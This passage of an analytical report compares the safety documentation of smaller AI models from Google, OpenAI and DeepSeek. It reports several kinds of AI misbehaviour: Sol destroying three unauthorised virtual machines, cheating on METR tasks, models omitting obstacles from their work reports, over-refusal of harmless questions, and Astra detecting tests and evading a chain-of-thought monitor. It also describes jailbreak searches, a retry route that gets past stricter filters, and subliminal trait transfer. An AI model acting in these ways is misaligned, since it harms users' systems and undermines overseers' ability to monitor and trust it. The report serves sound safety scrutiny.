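| 3.5 Flash-Lite | 3.1 Flash-Lite | −8.14 | −0.92 | +5.32 | +3.04 |

Small changes can add up to a larger one that no single card shows. Needless refusals rose in each of the four Flash models after 3 Flash, by about three points in total, while Google described them as low each time. In the multilingual test, 3.8 Flash lost almost exactly what 3.6 Flash had gained, which Google called a slight regression. These totals are rough, because Google keeps changing its tests and warns against comparing results across cards. It also says a manual review found that the losses were overwhelmingly false alarms or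 not egregious. Google could remove most of the difficulty by publishing each model's actual score and retesting the previous model in the same way.

Readers have to follow a chain of six model cards to find basic facts about 3.8 Flash. For training data, its card refers them to the 3.7 Flash card, which refers them to the 3.6 Flash card, and so on through 3.5 Flash and 3 Flash to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025). The entries on architecture, acceptable use and safety policies follow the same chain.

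Following the chain of cards can also lead to the wrong answer. Google gives March 2026 as the knowledge cutoff for Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, though it adds that the last two models' knowledge of some subjects stops at January 2025. Google published the 3 Pro card in November 2025, so unless it has updated the card since, the card cannot describe the three Flash models' newest training data. None of the cards in between describes that data either.

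### Gemini 4

Google unveiled its next generation on 30 September 2026 with Gemini 4 Argon, which it first gave to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Mills (2026) noted in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* that Google had gone a long time without a new model at the top of its range. Google's framework lets it skip a full assessment when it releases a model to a few trusted testers, if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. On 13 October, Dragan and Popa (2026) introduced the company's approach to the model's safety and security in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

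The main document for this model, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), runs to more than 90 pages, much longer than a Flash model card. It combines the threshold assessments with material on safeguards and alignment, and covers outside testing, resistance to jailbreaks, and whether the model recognises tests or deliberately underperforms in them. Google's claim about 3.6 Flash was hardest to check in the area of machine-learning research, and here Google used more than benchmarks. It also examined how AI was affecting its own research and found no significant acceleration of the whole process, although some parts of the work were becoming automated.

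Google released the cheaper models in November and named them after chemical elements instead of calling them Flash. Kavukcuoglu (2026) presented Hydrogen in *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* as a fast, cost-efficient model for agents and everyday tasks, the role Flash had in Gemini 3. Six days later, in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) promised "frontier-level intelligence" for complex coding and analysis at a lower cost.

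Google could also use Carbon, rather than Argon, as the reference model for showing that Hydrogen or Neon is no more dangerous than a larger model. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced Carbon on 28 October as Google's strongest model, with particular strengths in cybersecurity and long tasks, and Google made it generally available on 10 November. Carbon's results would provide a more current comparison than Argon's. For Neon, Google would also have to explain how a model with frontier-level intelligence differs from a new frontier model, which needs its own full assessment under Google's framework.

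## GPT-5 to GPT-6.2: one system card for every size

OpenAI used its August 2025 GPT-5 system card, which has an appendix for the mini and nano models, as the basis for documenting its next few releases. The December 2025 *Update to GPT-5 System Card* covers the GPT-5.2 family and describes its safety measures as largely the same as those for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

By July 2026, OpenAI had moved the smaller models into the main tables. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers Sol (the flagship at the time), Terra (a cheaper model) and Luna (the fastest and cheapest of the three). OpenAI treated all three as High in biology and cybersecurity, and below High in AI self-improvement.

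The names are easy to misread, because "Sol" meant the flagship in GPT-5.6 but a cheaper model from GPT-6 onwards, when Astra became the flagship. *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) lists GPT-5.6 Sol at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. It lists GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol at half those prices, and GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 and $40.

The High ratings for Terra and Luna were new. OpenAI described GPT-5.6 as the first time that "smaller and faster members" had been rated High in any category, so no earlier mini or nano model can have had that rating. OpenAI had already given it to the full-sized GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 for cybersecurity. In May 2026 it had also treated GPT-5.5 Instant, a fast model for everyday chat, as High in both areas, the first Instant model with that rating, but it apparently did not count Instant as a smaller member of a family.

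### Which tests OpenAI ran on which GPT-5.6 model

OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners, a limit it said the US government had requested. Its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), presented Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price. The general release and the 80-page card followed on 9 July.

Terra and Luna have results for most of the tests of behaviour and for the tests that OpenAI uses to decide whether a model is High. Most of the more demanding work covers Sol alone:

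| Test | Models with reported results | Reason given for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Disallowed content, in text and images | all three | |
| Overwriting users' work; asking before risky actions | all three | |
| Prompt injection | all three | |
| Health advice and mental-health conversations | all three | |
| Refusals on biology and hacking | all three | |
| Biology and hacking tests for the High threshold | all three | |
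| Control over the chain of thought | Sol and Terra | none |
| Simulated use in ChatGPT and inside OpenAI | Sol | method still being rolled out |
| Whether a monitor can detect misbehaviour in the chain of thought | Sol | none |
| Reasoning about being graded or monitored | Sol | none |
| Biology tests for the Critical threshold | Sol | none |
| Hacking test for the Critical threshold | Sol | Terra and Luna are weaker on other hacking tests |
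| Capability and alignment tests by outside organisations | Sol | none |

On AI self-improvement, OpenAI discusses the scores of Sol and Terra but never mentions Luna's, though it concluded that all three were below High.

The simulated use estimates how often a model would break OpenAI's rules in ordinary use, which the other behavioural tests do not. OpenAI wrote its standard prompts around cases that earlier models had handled badly, so failure rates on them don't show how often a model fails in ordinary use. For the simulation, OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had Sol write a new final answer to each, and counted the answers that broke its rules. It predicted, for example, that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of Sol's answers would violate the harassment policy. There is no such forecast for Terra or Luna, even though a cheap model may well handle more conversations than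 an expensive one.

OpenAI also simulated coding work done by its own staff. Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to do things a user would strongly object to, although the rate was low. In one real case, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. When Sol could not find them, it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking. OpenAI did not examine Terra or Luna for such overreach in the simulation.

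### How Sol's results covered Terra and Luna

In VulnLMP, OpenAI's hacking test for the Critical threshold, Sol had access to widely used, well-defended software, including browsers, and tools for pursuing many lines of attack over several days. Sol found credible memory flaws and sometimes gained limited control over the program it was attacking, but never produced a complete working exploit. OpenAI applied this result to Terra and Luna because they were "smaller and less capable on proxy evals", such as its set of hacking challenges.

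This is a reasonable use of a reference model. On the hacking tests where OpenAI gives the models' order, Sol came first, Terra second and Luna third. Terra also performed at about the level of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had already placed below Critical. A weaker model could still be better than Sol at long investigations, but it would have to be much better to reach Critical, since Sol itself did not.

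In biology, OpenAI reached the same conclusion about all three models without explaining why Sol's scores were enough to support it. In one of its three tests for the Critical threshold, a model must predict which of five similar proteins will bind to a target. Sol scored 7.6% with four attempts, against a threshold of 30%. In another, Sol had to design DNA sequences that bind strongly to certain proteins, and it beat a free design tool 13.7% of the time, against a threshold of 90%.

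Scores on these tests do not always rise with general ability. GPT-5.5 scored 13.8% at designing DNA, slightly better than Sol, and GPT-5.4 did better than GPT-5.5 at predicting binding. Terra or Luna might therefore have outscored Sol, so the argument that worked for hacking is weaker here. The conclusion is plausible because Sol was far below the thresholds on these two tests. Sol came much closer on the third test, which involved predicting how well altered virus shells package their contents, scoring 0.529 against a threshold of 0.600. But OpenAI explained a month later that it goes by the majority of the three tests, so a high score on this one would not have changed the outcome.

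### Outside evaluators tested only the flagship

Five outside organisations reported on the capabilities or alignment of GPT-5.6, and all their published results concern Sol:

- SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risk, found record scores on several expert-level biology tests.
- Irregular, a security company, found hacking ability equal to or slightly better than GPT-5.5's.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, had Sol attack a simulated company network in 32 steps. Sol finished the attack in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5.
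- METR detected so much cheating on its software tasks that it did not consider its usual measure of autonomy reliable for Sol.
- Apollo Research found no sign that Sol was much more likely than earlier models to scheme in a way that could lead to catastrophe.

In this respect the GPT-5.6 card is less complete than some of OpenAI's older ones, since METR and Apollo had tested o1-mini in 2024 and o4-mini in 2025. The gap matters most for Terra. OpenAI's own tests place Terra near GPT-5.5 in hacking, so it might complete the UK AISI's attack about as often as GPT-5.5 did, but no published result confirms this. METR's finding is even harder to apply to Terra, because a tendency to cheat depends on training, and OpenAI linked it to Sol's greater persistence.

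Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6*, found the card a light read and thought it lacked many things that Anthropic includes in its cards. His complaint covers Sol as well as the smaller models.

### Where size made a difference

The behavioural results show no general advantage for the flagship. In this selection, higher scores are better:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not overwriting users' work | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
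| The same, while also completing the task | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Resisting hidden instructions in search results and function calls | not given | 0.910 | 0.946 | 0.897 |
| Hard prompts about violent crime | 0.940 | 0.934 | 0.952 | 0.940 |
| Hard prompts about gore | 0.800 | 0.708 | 0.600 | 0.585 |
| Long conversations about self-harm | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.947 | 0.905 |
| Safe answers on severe biological misuse | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.950 | 0.946 |
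| Health questions from clinicians (out of 100) | 51.8 | 60.5 | 57.7 | 55.7 |

The first two rows show the clearest effect of size. OpenAI planted changes in a user's files and checked whether the model preserved them while doing a coding task. Luna failed about 27% of the time and Sol about 17%. Earlier models were given extra instructions to be careful. OpenAI replaced these with training for GPT-5.6, and all three sizes scored below GPT-5.5. Overwriting a user's work is closely related to the overreach that OpenAI looked for in its simulated coding work, but OpenAI left the model with the worst score on the simpler test out of this more realistic one.

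The smaller models did at least as well as the flagship, Sol, in most categories of disallowed content. Terra scored higher than Sol in seven of the eight categories and Luna did in six, though most of the differences are too small to mean much. Both smaller models did considerably worse on gore. In the simulated conversations about self-harm, however, Sol, the most expensive model, did worst, with a rate of unsafe responses nearly three times Terra's. These conversations are deliberately difficult, so the rates do not apply to ordinary users, but the result is relevant to a company choosing a model for a counselling service.

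OpenAI's written account of the jailbreak results covers only Sol, which resisted attacks about as well as GPT-5.5. On 3 August OpenAI added another test to the online card, for all the GPT-5.6 models. The test uses GPT-Red, an automated attacker that learns new strategies by competing against other models and is particularly good at prompt injection.

Sol did worse than Terra in one test related to monitoring. As it had with o3, OpenAI tested whether the models could control their reasoning, for instance by avoiding certain words in it, because a model that can do this might also be able to hide its reasoning. When the reasoning was about 5,000 tokens long, Sol succeeded 1.3% of the time, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5. Both rates are very small. Terra's success rate was low, like that of earlier models, so using the flagship's result for the cheaper model would have made it look harder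 to monitor than it was.

### Capability scores and reasoning effort

For many of its capability tests, OpenAI replaced the single score with a curve that shows how performance changes with reasoning effort, the amount of thinking a model does before it answers. This helps compare model sizes because a small model at high effort may match a large one at low effort. Two models can also reach the same peak score at very different costs. But OpenAI presents the curves as charts and states only the most important scores in the text.

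Size made little difference to the High rating in biology. Four tests inform that rating, and each has a threshold based on how well human experts do:

| Test | Threshold | Highest GPT-5.6 score |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | Sol, 55.5% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Sol, 43.5% |
| Hands-on knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | Terra, 84.1% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | Sol, 48.0% |

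OpenAI counted three of the four as above the threshold. As a precaution, it treated all the models as High. Terra's lead on the third test is probably unimportant, because GPT-5.5 had scored higher still and OpenAI suspected the test had become too easy to separate strong models.

The sizes were further apart in cybersecurity. OpenAI tested them on 63 hacking challenges that GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier coding model, had rarely solved. Sol solved 96.7% of them. Terra came between GPT-5.5 and Sol, and Luna between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but all three sizes exceeded the High threshold. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, Luna performed about as well as GPT-5.4 and Terra about as well as GPT-5.5. Since OpenAI had rated GPT-5.4 High for cybersecurity, a lower rating for Luna would have been inconsistent.

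### Safeguards that differ by size

Models with the same High rating could have different safeguards, because OpenAI adapted them to what each model can do. It required each set to sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm.

All three models have safety training and a two-stage filter. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns biology or hacking. If it does, a second model reasons about the content and blocks any answer that is too dangerous. OpenAI can also restrict or ban accounts that keep asking for dangerous help.

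Sol and Terra also have what OpenAI calls activation classifiers, which monitor the model's internal activity while it writes. If the activity resembles what comes before harmful content, the system pauses the answer and runs a separate check, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. The classifiers also help decide which conversations go to the second stage of the ordinary filter. Luna has no activation classifiers and relies on an updated version of the topic classifier from GPT-5.5 and earlier models.

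OpenAI attributes the differences between the three sets of safeguards to the models' different capabilities, but does not explain this omission. Cost or time may be part of the reason, because activation patterns differ between models and OpenAI has to train the classifiers separately for each one. A lighter filter is defensible for a model that is less capable at hacking, but it is harder to justify in biology, where OpenAI treated Luna as High for the same reasons as the other two models.

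OpenAI does not report separately for each model how well the safeguards work. It reports that its filter caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology cases in a test set and 80.6% of the hacking cases. It gives one figure for each subject, although Luna's filter lacks a component that the other models' filters have. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests without being redesigned. The best one initially got past all the safeguards on 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and on none after OpenAI made changes. OpenAI names only Sol in describing this test.

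Outside experts at UK AISI also attacked the safeguards and found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks, but UK AISI expected to find more. OpenAI doesn't say which model UK AISI attacked, so readers can't tell whether anyone outside the company tried to break Luna's safeguards.

This gap may also affect Sol's users. OpenAI made Sol's hacking filters much stricter than before, and they block some harmless requests. ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, therefore let users retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model, which OpenAI does not name. Users can retry harmful prompts this way too, and blocking those then depends on the less capable model's own safeguards.

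### The August update

On 6 August OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with new versions of Sol and Luna. Plus and Pro subscribers got Sol, and users on the free and cheapest plans got a new default model, evidently Luna. The July versions stayed in Codex and ChatGPT Work, so two models were in use under each name. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a 28-page system card for the new versions, distinguishes them from the old ones by month and does not cover Terra.

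OpenAI again treated both models as High in biology and cybersecurity, but the evidence for Luna's cybersecurity rating was weaker than before. Luna passed the High threshold on the hacking challenges but fell below it on CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can consistently find and exploit flaws in web applications. It also completed only eight of 13 simulated network attacks, compared with ten of 12 for Sol, nine of 13 for GPT-5.4 and ten of 13 for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI could have used these results to argue for a lower rating and lighter safeguards, but it kept Luna at High.

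OpenAI ran the behavioural tests at the lowest reasoning setting, which most people use, and the capability tests at the highest. This may explain why the gap between the sizes on the health questions from clinicians widened from less than five points in July to 9.9, with Sol scoring 54.0 and Luna 44.1. Sol's factual error rate was roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets of prompts. Luna's was also roughly 60% lower on difficult medical, legal and financial questions, but only about 30% lower on the other two sets.

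The order of the models also changed on some tests. Luna had the worst gore score of the three in July, at 0.585, but in August it scored 0.865, better than Sol's 0.765. It also scored better than Sol on sexual content, 0.974 to 0.914. The new versions and the lower reasoning setting could both have contributed. A reader relying on Luna's July result would have misjudged the August model, even though its name and size were the same.

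OpenAI did not repeat the test on virus shells, saying that Sol had already scored far below the threshold on the other two biology tests for Critical. It also skipped all the tests of AI self-improvement, on the grounds that the new Sol was about as capable as the old one. OpenAI gave no separate reason for Luna and reported no scores for it on the Critical biology tests. The August card has no chapter on alignment and no results from outside evaluators, so Luna's alignment remained largely undocumented as OpenAI was making the model available to many more people.

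### GPT-6 and GPT-6.2

OpenAI did not keep to a single card for GPT-6. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, covers the flagship. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) followed on 7 October, and the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) documented another cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October.

Separate documents make the sizes harder to compare, but these two cover more of the smaller models' behaviour than the GPT-5.6 cards did. Both have a chapter on alignment that includes tests of whether the models respect warnings, accept an automatic reviewer's decisions, and deceive users.

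OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, again covers different model sizes together, this time Astra and the cheaper Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Sol as an "efficient, versatile model for everyday work". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), Sol came within half a point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a test of the quality of AI-written code, at about a fifth of the cost.

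The ratings, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes from the card, are no longer identical:

| Area | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Critical | Critical |
| Biological and chemical weapons | High | High |
| AI self-improvement | High | below High |

A year and a half after releasing GPT-4.1 nano with no system card, OpenAI was selling a cheaper model that it had given its highest possible rating for hacking. If OpenAI had documented only Astra, readers could have correctly inferred Sol's ratings for hacking and weapons but would have overestimated its rating for self-improvement. They could not have seen that difference from the two models' nearly equal coding scores either.

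OpenAI's alignment summary covers both models this time. They performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Two of the more worrying findings that Mowshowitz lists are about the new Astra alone. It showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading a monitor that read its chain of thought.

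OpenAI also strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation. A competitor's distilled copy of Astra would lack OpenAI's filters and account monitoring.

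## DeepSeek-R1's distilled models: whether safety behaviour survives distillation

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 and of six smaller models that it had trained on R1's outputs. American developers rarely disclose how they make their smaller models, but DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the training in detail. This makes the six models a good case for testing whether distillation passes on a model's refusals as well as its skills.

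R1 has 671 billion parameters and the students have between 1.5 and 70 billion. DeepSeek started from open-weight models that other companies had already built, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family, and trained each one on about 800,000 examples. The results on reasoning tests were striking:

| Model | Competition maths (AIME 2024) | Postgraduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Coding problems (LiveCodeBench) | Competitive programming (Codeforces rating) |
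|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% | 954 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 1189 |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 50.4% | 49.0% | 39.6% | 1205 |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% | 1481 |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% | 1691 |
| Distilled Llama 70B | 70.0% | 65.2% | 57.5% | 1633 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% | 2029 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% | 759 |
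| o1-mini | 63.6% | 60.0% | 53.8% | 1820 |

The 7B student has about 1% of R1's parameters, yet it solved six times as many of the competition maths problems as GPT-4o. On the science questions, which depend more on knowledge, it only matched GPT-4o. The 32B student beat o1-mini on everything in the table except the Codeforces rating, so by January 2025 anyone with suitable hardware could run a model with roughly o1-mini's reasoning ability at home. OpenAI had published safety results for o1-mini and rated it Medium overall.

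### What the students learned from

DeepSeek trained the distilled models on 804,745 examples. Three-quarters were maths and code, about 178,000 were general tasks such as creative writing and role-play, and the rest were science and logic. DeepSeek lists no safety category. The general examples include some of the data DeepSeek used to train V3, its earlier chat model, so they may contain some refusals, but DeepSeek doesn't say how many.

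The order of training also matters. DeepSeek first trained R1 to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. It then had that unfinished version write the reasoning examples, kept only the correct answers, and used the full set of examples for R1's next round of training. It trained R1 to be harmless only after that, in a second round of reinforcement learning where a separate model, trained on 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe, scored R1's answers for safety.

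DeepSeek trained the distilled models only on examples, without reinforcement learning, because it wanted to show how well distillation worked by itself. The examples came from a version of R1 that had not yet had its own harmlessness training, so the distilled models could not copy any refusals R1 learned in that last stage.

### The safety information DeepSeek published

*DeepSeek-R1* now includes a long safety report, but the report uses benchmark results that DeepSeek recorded in April 2025, so it cannot have accompanied the January release. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) covered the findings in September, when the paper appeared in *Nature*. The report tests R1 and V3 but none of the six distilled models.

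A reader might hope to use R1's results for the students, but the results depend heavily on a filter outside the model. On DeepSeek's own service, software checks each user's message for risky keywords, and V3 then reviews the flagged conversations and can have an answer withdrawn. DeepSeek measured the share of unsafe answers with and without this system, using 1,120 questions in Chinese and English and then adding jailbreaks to them:

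| Model | Unsafe answers | Unsafe answers to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 with the filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |

Downloaded copies of the distilled models come without the filter, so R1's safety figures with the filter don't apply to them. R1's figures without the filter are also a poor guide, because the distilled models started from different networks and did not go through R1's harmlessness training. DeepSeek recommends that developers who deploy R1 build a similar filter.

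In its safety report, DeepSeek tested only behaviour, including discrimination, help with crime, and differences between 50 languages. It did not measure how much R1 could help someone make a weapon or carry out a cyberattack, so neither R1 nor its distilled models have the kind of capability results that OpenAI had published for o3-mini.

### Tests of the students

Researchers at the telecommunications company China Unicom tested all six students in Chinese. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, compared each one with the ordinary "instruct" version of the same Qwen or Llama model, which its developer had trained to follow instructions. One test used multiple-choice questions on identifying risky content. The other asked risky questions and measured how often the model refused and how often its answer was harmful.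 Each cell gives the instruct model's result first and the student's second:

| Model | Risky content identified | Risky questions refused | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 51.5% → 54.4% | 59.0% → 59.0% | 15.8% → 7.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 70.0% → 66.5% | 64.2% → 60.5% | 7.1% → 3.0% |
| Llama 8B | 69.2% → 76.5% | 60.7% → 59.4% | 3.7% → 3.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 91.6% → 81.9% | 63.9% → 59.4% | 0.0% → 1.3% |
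| Qwen 32B | 87.7% → 82.1% | 63.7% → 62.9% | 0.0% → 0.9% |
| Llama 70B | 87.4% → 82.6% | 52.5% → 55.1% | 6.9% → 3.5% |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that distillation harms safety, and four of the six distilled models got worse at identifying risky content. All six got worse at recognising discrimination, the 7B model by 25 percentage points. But refusal rates rose or fell by less than five points, and harmful answers became less common in four of the six. The distilled models' refusals were often less constructive, however. In three of the Qwen models, the share of risky questions answered responsibly, with some positive guidance, fell by more than ten points.

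Another problem with the comparison is that Zhang and colleagues treat the instruct models as the students' starting points, although according to DeepSeek only the 70B Llama student started from one. The other five started from base models, which had not had that training. For those five, the table shows how two models of the same size differ, which is useful to someone choosing between them, but it can't show that distillation removed anything.

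Only the 70B Llama model has a true before-and-after comparison. After distillation, it was worse at identifying risky content, slightly more likely to refuse, and half as likely to give a harmful answer. Part of the improvement may come from better Chinese, which is how Zhang and colleagues explain the 8B Llama model's gains, so results in English could differ.

Test results for a distilled model can also be mistaken for results about its teacher. Arrieta and Ugarte (2025), in *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, ran 1,260 test prompts on a beta version of o3-mini and on what they call "DeepSeek-R1 (70b version)". o3-mini gave unsafe responses 1.2% of the time, and the DeepSeek model 12%. R1 itself has 671 billion parameters, so the 70B version was evidently the distilled Llama model. The tenfold gap is evidence that this distilled model was much less safe than o3-mini, a small model with a full system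 card, but readers who saw only the title would have thought the finding was about R1.

### What distillation does to a student that already refuses

Later experiments give a clearer answer because their student models had already had safety training. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that distilling such students on entirely harmless tasks made them more useful but also more likely to comply with harmful requests, across several model families. The prompt template, the fixed wording and markers placed around each prompt in training, made the decline in safety worse. The experiments used only general instruction data and a light form of fine-tuning, so the size of the effect could differ in a full-scale distillation, although the researchers expect the same direction.

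Distillation damages some safety behaviours but not others. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares three ways of turning an ordinary chat (instruct) model into a reasoning model: fine-tuning on examples, reinforcement learning, and distillation from a reasoning teacher. The distilled models refused 32% of harmless questions about ethics, compared with 0.52% for the instruct models. But when asked about events after their training data ended, they declined only 8.15% of the time, although declining would often have been the honest response. Distillation did best of the three methods on privacy, and in one attack setting the leak rate fell from 96.53% to 49.70%.

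These models refused too many requests on one subject and too few on another, so their overall refusal rate could look normal. A developer would need to test each kind of behaviour separately to find out how distillation had changed a model.

*DART* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Its student model learned to reason about when it is appropriate to treat demographic groups differently, but did not learn the unstated limits that kept its teacher's answers safe. *DART* hypothesises that distillation passes on the explicit knowledge needed for a task but loses the implicit constraints on how to use it. This hypothesis comes from one fairly narrow task, but it fits DeepSeek's case, where most of the examples were maths and code.

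Teaching a student model explicit safety reasoning helps, but doesn't make it as safe as its teacher. In deliberative alignment, a developer trains a model to reason through its safety rules before it answers. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) examines students that learned this reasoning from a range of teachers. The students remained less safe than their teachers, and a more capable teacher did not always produce a smaller gap. They were also inconsistent, sometimes giving unsafe answers to questions they could handle safely. The paper attributes part of this to behaviour retained from the student's base model. This is a reason to test the finished student even when its teacher is well documented and the developer has tried to pass on the teacher's safety behaviour.

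### Restoring safety with more training

Further fine-tuning can repair the loss. Zhang and colleagues wrote about 50,000 examples, some on subjects such as discrimination and some on ordinary reasoning, and fine-tuned R1 and all six students on them. Accuracy at identifying risky content rose by 10.72 percentage points, the refusal rate rose by 18.39, and harmful answers fell by 1.45. The models' reasoning did not decline significantly. The extra data was about a sixteenth of what DeepSeek had used for the distillation, so the students' weak refusals were largely due to what DeepSeek chose to include in that data.

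The source of the new safety examples affects how much reasoning ability the student loses. *ThinkSafe* (2026) trains the student on examples it generated itself when given an instruction that steers it towards refusing. Examples from larger teachers did not consistently give a better balance between safety and reasoning. Two models of similar size but from different families still lost some reasoning ability when trained on each other's examples. Removing the reasoning from the safety examples also lowered the 8B DeepSeek student's average score on reasoning tests from 67.57% to 64.1%.

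A developer can also choose which of a teacher's behaviours to pass on. *SafeSteer* (2026) altered a teacher to refuse so readily that it rejected nearly all of 805 harmless requests, then distilled its refusals into students built on four different models. None of the students became overcautious.

These results suggest that a student model's safety depends mainly on its own training data and the model it started from. The teacher's safety record is weak evidence about either.

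### Subliminal learning

So far, what a student learned could be explained by what was visibly in its training data. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described an exception, which they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They kept only the outputs that consisted entirely of numbers in the right format, then fine-tuned a student on them. When asked for its favorite animal, the student named the teacher's far more often than before, although no animal had appeared in its training data.

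The effect depended on the teacher and student sharing the same base model. Some mathematics shows why. Suppose both start with parameters θ, and a little training moves the teacher to θ + d, where d contains its new trait. Let J(x) be the matrix that describes how a model's output on the text x changes when its parameters change slightly. The teacher's output on x then differs from the student's by about J(x)d. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by

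s = η · average of J(x)ᵀJ(x)d

where η is the size of the step and the average runs over the training texts. To see whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, take the dot product of the two changes:

d · s = η · average of |J(x)d|²

This can't be negative, whatever the texts are about, so the student moves towards the teacher or, at worst, neither towards it nor away. The argument fails if the two models start from different parameters, because their outputs then differ for many reasons unrelated to the trait. It also covers only a single small step and doesn't show how large the effect is.

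The effect proved fragile in later work. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reproduced it in a Qwen model and a Gemma model but not in Llama 3.1. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose size is called its rank. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

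The result also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. Before training, a Qwen model named the wolf 8.9% of the time. After training at the best rank, it did so 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training, but only 12.9% of the time with no system prompt.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on traits, which is convincing for the open-weight models they tested. But Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 family, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service works, so outsiders can't tell whether the same explanation applies there.

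The distilled R1 models probably gained nothing this way, good or bad, because R1 comes from DeepSeek's own base model and they come from Qwen and Llama. A smaller model that a developer prunes from its flagship is different because it starts with some of the flagship's weights. Inspecting its training data for unwanted content might not be enough, and its safety document would be more useful if it named the network the model started from.

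### gpt-oss: capability tests on the larger model only

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b (about 117 billion parameters) and gpt-oss-20b (about 21 billion), with a joint model card. The smaller one can run on a machine with 16 GB of memory, which many ordinary computers have.

OpenAI was publishing the weights, so it tested how dangerous an attacker could make the models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it first trained the larger model to comply with unsafe requests. It then trained one version further on biology, with web browsing and data from experts, and another on hacking challenges. Neither version reached OpenAI's "High" capability level. METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method, and OpenAI adopted 11 of their 22 recommendations.

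OpenAI did all of this with gpt-oss-120b. Its research paper on the method, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), gives the reason in passing, that this was "the more capable" of the two. The model card draws its conclusion about High for gpt-oss-120b alone, and readers have to extend it to gpt-oss-20b themselves. For behaviour, however, OpenAI tested both sizes:

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
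|---|---|---|
| Competition maths with tools (AIME 2025) | 97.9% | 98.7% |
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 62.4% | 60.7% |
| Postgraduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 80.1% | 71.5% |
| Health conversations (HealthBench) | 57.6% | 42.5% |
| Short factual questions answered correctly (SimpleQA) | 16.8% | 6.7% |
| Jailbreaks about non-violent crime resisted | 97.9% | 96.0% |
| Hard prompts about violent crime handled safely | 81.7% | 74.4% |
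| Keeping a phrase secret on a developer's instructions | 90.9% | 66.1% |

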